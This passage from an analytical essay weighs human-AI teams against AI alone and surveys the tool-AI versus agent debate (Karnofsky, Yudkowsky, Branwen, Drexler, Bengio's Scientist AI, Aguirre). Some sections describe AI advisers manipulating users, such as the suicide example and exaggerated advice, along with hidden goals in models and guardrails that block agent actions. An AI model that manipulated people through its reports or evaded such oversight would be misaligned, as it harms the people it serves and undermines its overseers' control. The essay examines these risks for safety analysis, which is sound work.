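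People and machines can also do better together without one person deciding when to overrule the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which researchers pooled the answers of people and AI systems. The mixed groups were more accurate than either doctors or AI systems alone, because people and machines tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. This supports Brooks's belief that a human mind has something to contribute, though pooling separate opinions is far from the close partnership he wanted to build.

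### What this means for a human in the loop

Many organisations put a human in the loop by letting a person make the final decision on each of the machine's answers. On this evidence, that is a poor way to improve accuracy when the machine is more accurate than the person. There may be other reasons to involve a person, such as keeping control of the system, but those have to be justified separately.

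Designers can do better by dividing the work so that each side does the parts it is good at. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work in advance, and their small gain could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results against both baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Designers can also collect the person's judgement before showing the machine's, so that the two stay independent enough to combine. Where people can override the machine, someone should track how often their overrides are right. For yes/no decisions, overrides make results worse if fewer than half are right.

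That count is hard to get because an organisation normally sees only what the team produced. Khosravi and Huo consider the team worth keeping only if it beats both the person alone and the machine alone. To test this, they propose having some tasks done again by one or the other. They choose the tasks at random but favour those where the missing result is hard to predict, cheap to obtain, or needed for the closer of the two comparisons.

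### Protein models and fluid equations

Brooks's own GRIP-75 system helped biochemists fit a molecule into a density map by hand, and software has since automated much of that work. ModelAngelo, which Jamali and colleagues described in *Automated model building and protein identification in cryo-EM maps* (2024), does a closely related job by itself. Its maps come from electron microscopes rather than X-rays, and a neural network combines each map with what it has learned about protein sequences and structures. Its protein models are about as good as those that experts build, and it identifies unknown proteins in a map better than experts do.

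The experts had built their models with older graphics software, but Brooks's inequality assumes that the person and the machine have tools from the same period, so this result does not refute it. A fair test would compare ModelAngelo with a biochemist who starts from ModelAngelo's model and corrects it.

A case from mathematics seems to favour him. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and there is a famous prize for settling whether their solutions can break down. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that a fluid's speed can become infinite under a smooth outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with much help from AI, proved that this can happen without an outside force, as Terence Tao recounted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced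 Navier-Stokes singularity*. Their result is stronger because zero force is a special case of a smooth force.

But the two mathematicians worked on a different problem with different models, and they finished more than two months later, after OpenAI had published its proof. The agents also may not have worked alone in Brooks's sense. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen the work. If he is right, the machine's result contained a human idea. To test the inequality, someone would have to give the same unsolved problems to mathematicians with a model and to that model alone, with the same time and computing power, and count what each side proved.

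## Can AI be kept a tool, and does Brooks's argument help?

Brooks argued that a person with a machine gets better results than a machine alone. Safety writers who want AI to stay a tool usually argue that a tool would be easier to control. They use "tool AI" to mean a system that gives information or carries out bounded tasks for a person, without pursuing goals of its own in the world as an agent does. A tool could be safer than an agent without getting better results, and vice versa.

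Both arguments bear on what a company loses by keeping people in charge. If a person with a machine always beats the machine alone, the company loses nothing in quality, and a rival that removes people falls behind. If Brooks's inequality fails, the company that keeps people in charge spends more on wages and works more slowly. Its results are also worse if its staff overrule good answers, as people often did in the team experiments. Developers who leave people out may then take its customers.

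Even if Brooks was right, his inequality protects human control less than it seems to. It compares the best results a person and machine can achieve together with the best a machine can achieve alone, so a company could still remove the person to save time or money. It also doesn't require the person to be in charge. A chemist might improve an agent's work with an idea but be unable to stop the agent, while a supervisor who can stop it might contribute nothing to the result.

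### Karnofsky's proposal and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tool AI in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his critique of a small organisation that worked on the dangers of AI smarter than people. His example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, ignore it or change the settings.

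*Tools versus agents* quotes his general definition. Both kinds of system calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects and the alternatives. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering, the system might find two plans, to kill everyone or to cure all diseases. A tool would only display them, and a person could reject the first.

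AI can be kept a tool only if programmers can separate calculating from acting, the display does not mislead, and tools are useful enough that people will settle for them. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software already met the first condition. He saw no reason for a program to deceive its user if nothing in it rewarded deception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Karnofsky had sketched a program that runs through every possible action, predicts each outcome and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a route planner doesn't check every route. It uses shortcuts, so its answer depends on how it searches as well as on what the user wanted. Harder problems require inventing new search methods. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to show that 20 moves are enough to solve any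 Rubik's Cube, and a machine that improved on such results would have to do original research and write its own code.

Yudkowsky also doubted that a person could check the answers. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reasoning is a tree of billions of positions. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may not even be able to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring that people understand the machine's reports and that the reports prove accurate creates another problem. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost.

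That example assumes the machine chooses what to report based on how it will affect the reader, which Karnofsky had not proposed. But a summary of billions of positions leaves nearly everything out, and Karnofsky didn't say what rule should decide what stays in. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest for problems too hard for the user to check, which are the ones where the user most needs the machine.

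Yudkowsky also denied that most software gives advice, since computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. He treated chess programs that take human advice as an exception, found mainly where machines "can't yet do something humans do". Brooks thought people would always have something to add, but Yudkowsky expected that to end in one field after another. He allowed that tool AI "might be the right suggestion", but argued that it was neither obviously right nor obviously safe.

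### Would agents win anyway?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen considers whether people would settle for tools. Branwen's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that speeding up one step of a process can save no more than the time that step takes. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes, five for the machine and five for a person to check it. An infinitely fast machine would only halve the total. Once the machine needs just 30 seconds, the check takes up 91 per cent of the time, and removing the person becomes the obvious next improvement. Human judgement is then the bottleneck, as clerical preparation was in Licklider's diary.

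Branwen argued that people who rarely do the work themselves also lose the skill to check it, and come to approve whatever the machine proposes. Users also generally want the job done for them. A driver, for example, wants to arrive, preferably without driving, and good directions are only a substitute. Branwen thought regulation and fear of disasters might slow the move to agents, but the pressure to adopt them would remain.

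The economic premise is plausible for fast, repetitive work in which mistakes do little harm. It is less plausible where one error can ruin the company, or where customers and courts insist that a person be responsible for the decision.

Branwen's more original claim was that agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data learns faster. For example, a program looking for the point on a line where the right answer changes from no to yes needs roughly a thousand random examples to find it to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it can choose each example, it can halve the range every time and needs about ten. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

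But this argument uses the word "action" very broadly. Branwen counted it as an action when a network chooses which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on, and Karnofsky's tool could do both. AlphaGo played its training games inside a computer, and the finished program could simply show its moves to a person. Only learning that requires experiments in the outside world conflicts with Karnofsky's proposal, and people could carry out some of those experiments for the machine.

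Branwen also offered a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always refrain from acting and only answer questions. Like the argument that a person can always accept the machine's answer, this doesn't prove a strict advantage. An agent has to learn when not to act, which Branwen acknowledged may take a lot of data.

Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is not clearly just a tool. So many drivers follow its advice that it changes the traffic, and Branwen assumed that Google constantly tests variations on its users to increase usage. If so, the service as a whole pursues a goal, even though each driver uses it only as a map.

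### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needs a single general agent. He argued that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. If one of the services is to develop new services, the collection can become as general as any agent. He called such a collection "comprehensive AI services". Some services could be agents with limited tasks, and separate systems could test and criticise each other's work.

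In Drexler's example of engineering design, one component discusses what the client wants, another turns that into a technical specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. Human oversight is then "a source of value", because a design is only good if it gives people what they want. This is the closest Drexler came to Brooks's view, since it gives the person a lasting role, though only in saying what counts as success. It doesn't follow that the person will also improve the engineering.

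Drexler proposed that developers discourage manipulative advice by scoring it as though the client will follow it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the client follows it. An honest description persuades the client half the time, and an exaggerated one nine times out of ten. If developers train the adviser to maximise actual results, exaggeration raises its expected score from 5 to 9. Under Drexler's rule, the adviser scores 10 either way, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. The rule doesn't help if the adviser has overlooked a harmful side effect, and Drexler warned that competition could still favour whichever adviser is most appealing.

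He accepted that the need for speed would push people out of tactical decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares. But he argued that strategic decisions leave time to think, and that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. People could choose among them and stay competitive. This is a better argument for human control than Brooks's inequality, because it holds even if the person doesn't improve on the machine's performance, as long as they don't reduce it much. It still relies on strategic decisions staying slow, and on people understanding the options well enough to choose meaningfully among them.

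The assumption that separate, specialised systems would do most of the work looks weaker now that one language model can do many jobs. In a follow-up, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler kept his framework and applied it to such models. A general model can be part of a system with bounded tasks, but a user can also give the same model an open-ended goal. Drexler had admitted in 2019 that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents "unless actively prevented".

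### Scientist AI and limits by law

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a detailed design for a powerful system that is not an agent. They hold that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Their "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and almost no means to act. It would have two parts. The first, a world model, would produce theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. The second would take a question and estimate the probability of an answer, weighing the theories by how well the data support them. The system would treat "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate statements, so that it doesn't simply repeat what people say.

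Several measures are meant to keep the system from developing goals. It trains on fixed data, gets no reward for changing anything in the world, and keeps no memory between questions. Users can also ask for a prediction on the assumption that nobody will see it, so that an election forecast, for example, doesn't account for its own effect on voters.

Bengio and colleagues add that a theory with a hidden goal would be longer, and the system favours short theories. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely before the data are considered. The data cancel that penalty if the longer theory fits them 1,024 times better. Bengio and colleagues expect a hidden goal to make the fit worse, but call for more research on this. The guarantees also apply to an ideal that a real network, with limited computing power, can only approximate.

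In research, the Scientist AI would work out which experiments would best distinguish between rival theories, and people would run them. The machine would therefore guide the investigator's search, the reverse of what Brooks wanted in 1988. Bengio and colleagues argue that science can do without autonomous agents, but they did not compare their design with agents on real research problems. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

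Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will do harm and block the action if the risk is too high. This assumes other people will build agents. The Scientist AI could itself become an agent if a user, or a short program, repeatedly asked it what to do, did it and reported the result. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for legal and security measures, and say that only global coordination can end the race towards more autonomous systems.

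Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, set out such limits in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He worries most about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts protein structures can be extremely capable without being general or autonomous, and Aguirre wants more tools of that kind. He proposed stricter safety requirements as a system combines more of the three properties, and strict legal liability for developers who combine all three. He also proposed capping computing power at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations per second to run it.

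Computing power is much easier to measure than autonomy but is an imperfect substitute for it. As methods improve, developers can build a more capable agent under the same cap. Still, if a limit binds every developer, caution no longer puts any of them at a competitive disadvantage, even if people add nothing to a system's performance. Aguirre's approach needs enforcement, including across borders, whereas an argument from Brooks's inequality would have needed only self-interest.

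### The move to agents and the end of the "cyborg period"

Karnofsky expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools, and the early chatbots fitted that fairly well, since they answered questions and left the user to act. But a system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* had described the habit of writing a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible.

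The leading AI companies have since moved the same way. By 2025, as Bengio and colleagues noted, they were increasingly focused on building agents for almost any task a person can do. This suggests that the companies expect customers to prefer AI that completes a task over AI that only advises them on it, though it doesn't show that people have lost control of AI.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, including by disregarding the output or stopping the system. The stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it would stand even if oversight made the results slower or worse.

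The disadvantages of such a rule may depend on the field and the date. *Cyborg Periods* (2023), by Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, divides the history of a field into three stages. At first, people outperform machines. Then, in a "cyborg period", human-AI teams outperform both people alone and AI alone. Finally, AI alone does as well as the teams. If *H(t)* is the best that people can do alone at technology level *t*, the cyborg period lasts while *T(t)* is greater than both *H(t)* and *M(t)*. Brooks's inequality implies that this period never ends. Licklider expected it to end, but he wrote of a single interim for thinking in general, whereas Kulveit and Hadshar expected different fields to change at different times.

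During a cyborg period, a company has reason to keep people involved for both performance and control. Once people no longer improve performance, the company needs another reason to keep them, such as a law or its own fear of an accident.

### Who cites Brooks?

Brooks's argument resembles the case for tool AI, but the resemblance is not evidence that one led to the other. Branwen's essay uses human-computer chess as evidence but does not mention Brooks, Licklider or Engelbart. Branwen did suspect that someone had proposed tool AI before Karnofsky. Drexler's long list of references includes none of the three pioneers of augmentation. Bengio and colleagues compare their design with earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions. Yudkowsky listed people to whom tool AI had not been the obvious solution, including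 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Isaac Asimov, but he did not name Brooks, Licklider or Engelbart.

Brooks would in any case be an awkward precursor for Karnofsky's argument, because he used "tool" differently. He judged a tool by whether its user succeeded. An agent that runs a biochemist's simulations overnight could be an excellent tool by that standard and still be the kind of system Karnofsky warned against.

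"Intelligence amplification" can mislead in a similar way. Some safety writers use it to mean making people themselves more intelligent, for example through genetic selection, drugs or brain implants. Engelbart was willing to consider special drugs as part of his system, but Brooks meant computers that help people use the minds they already have.
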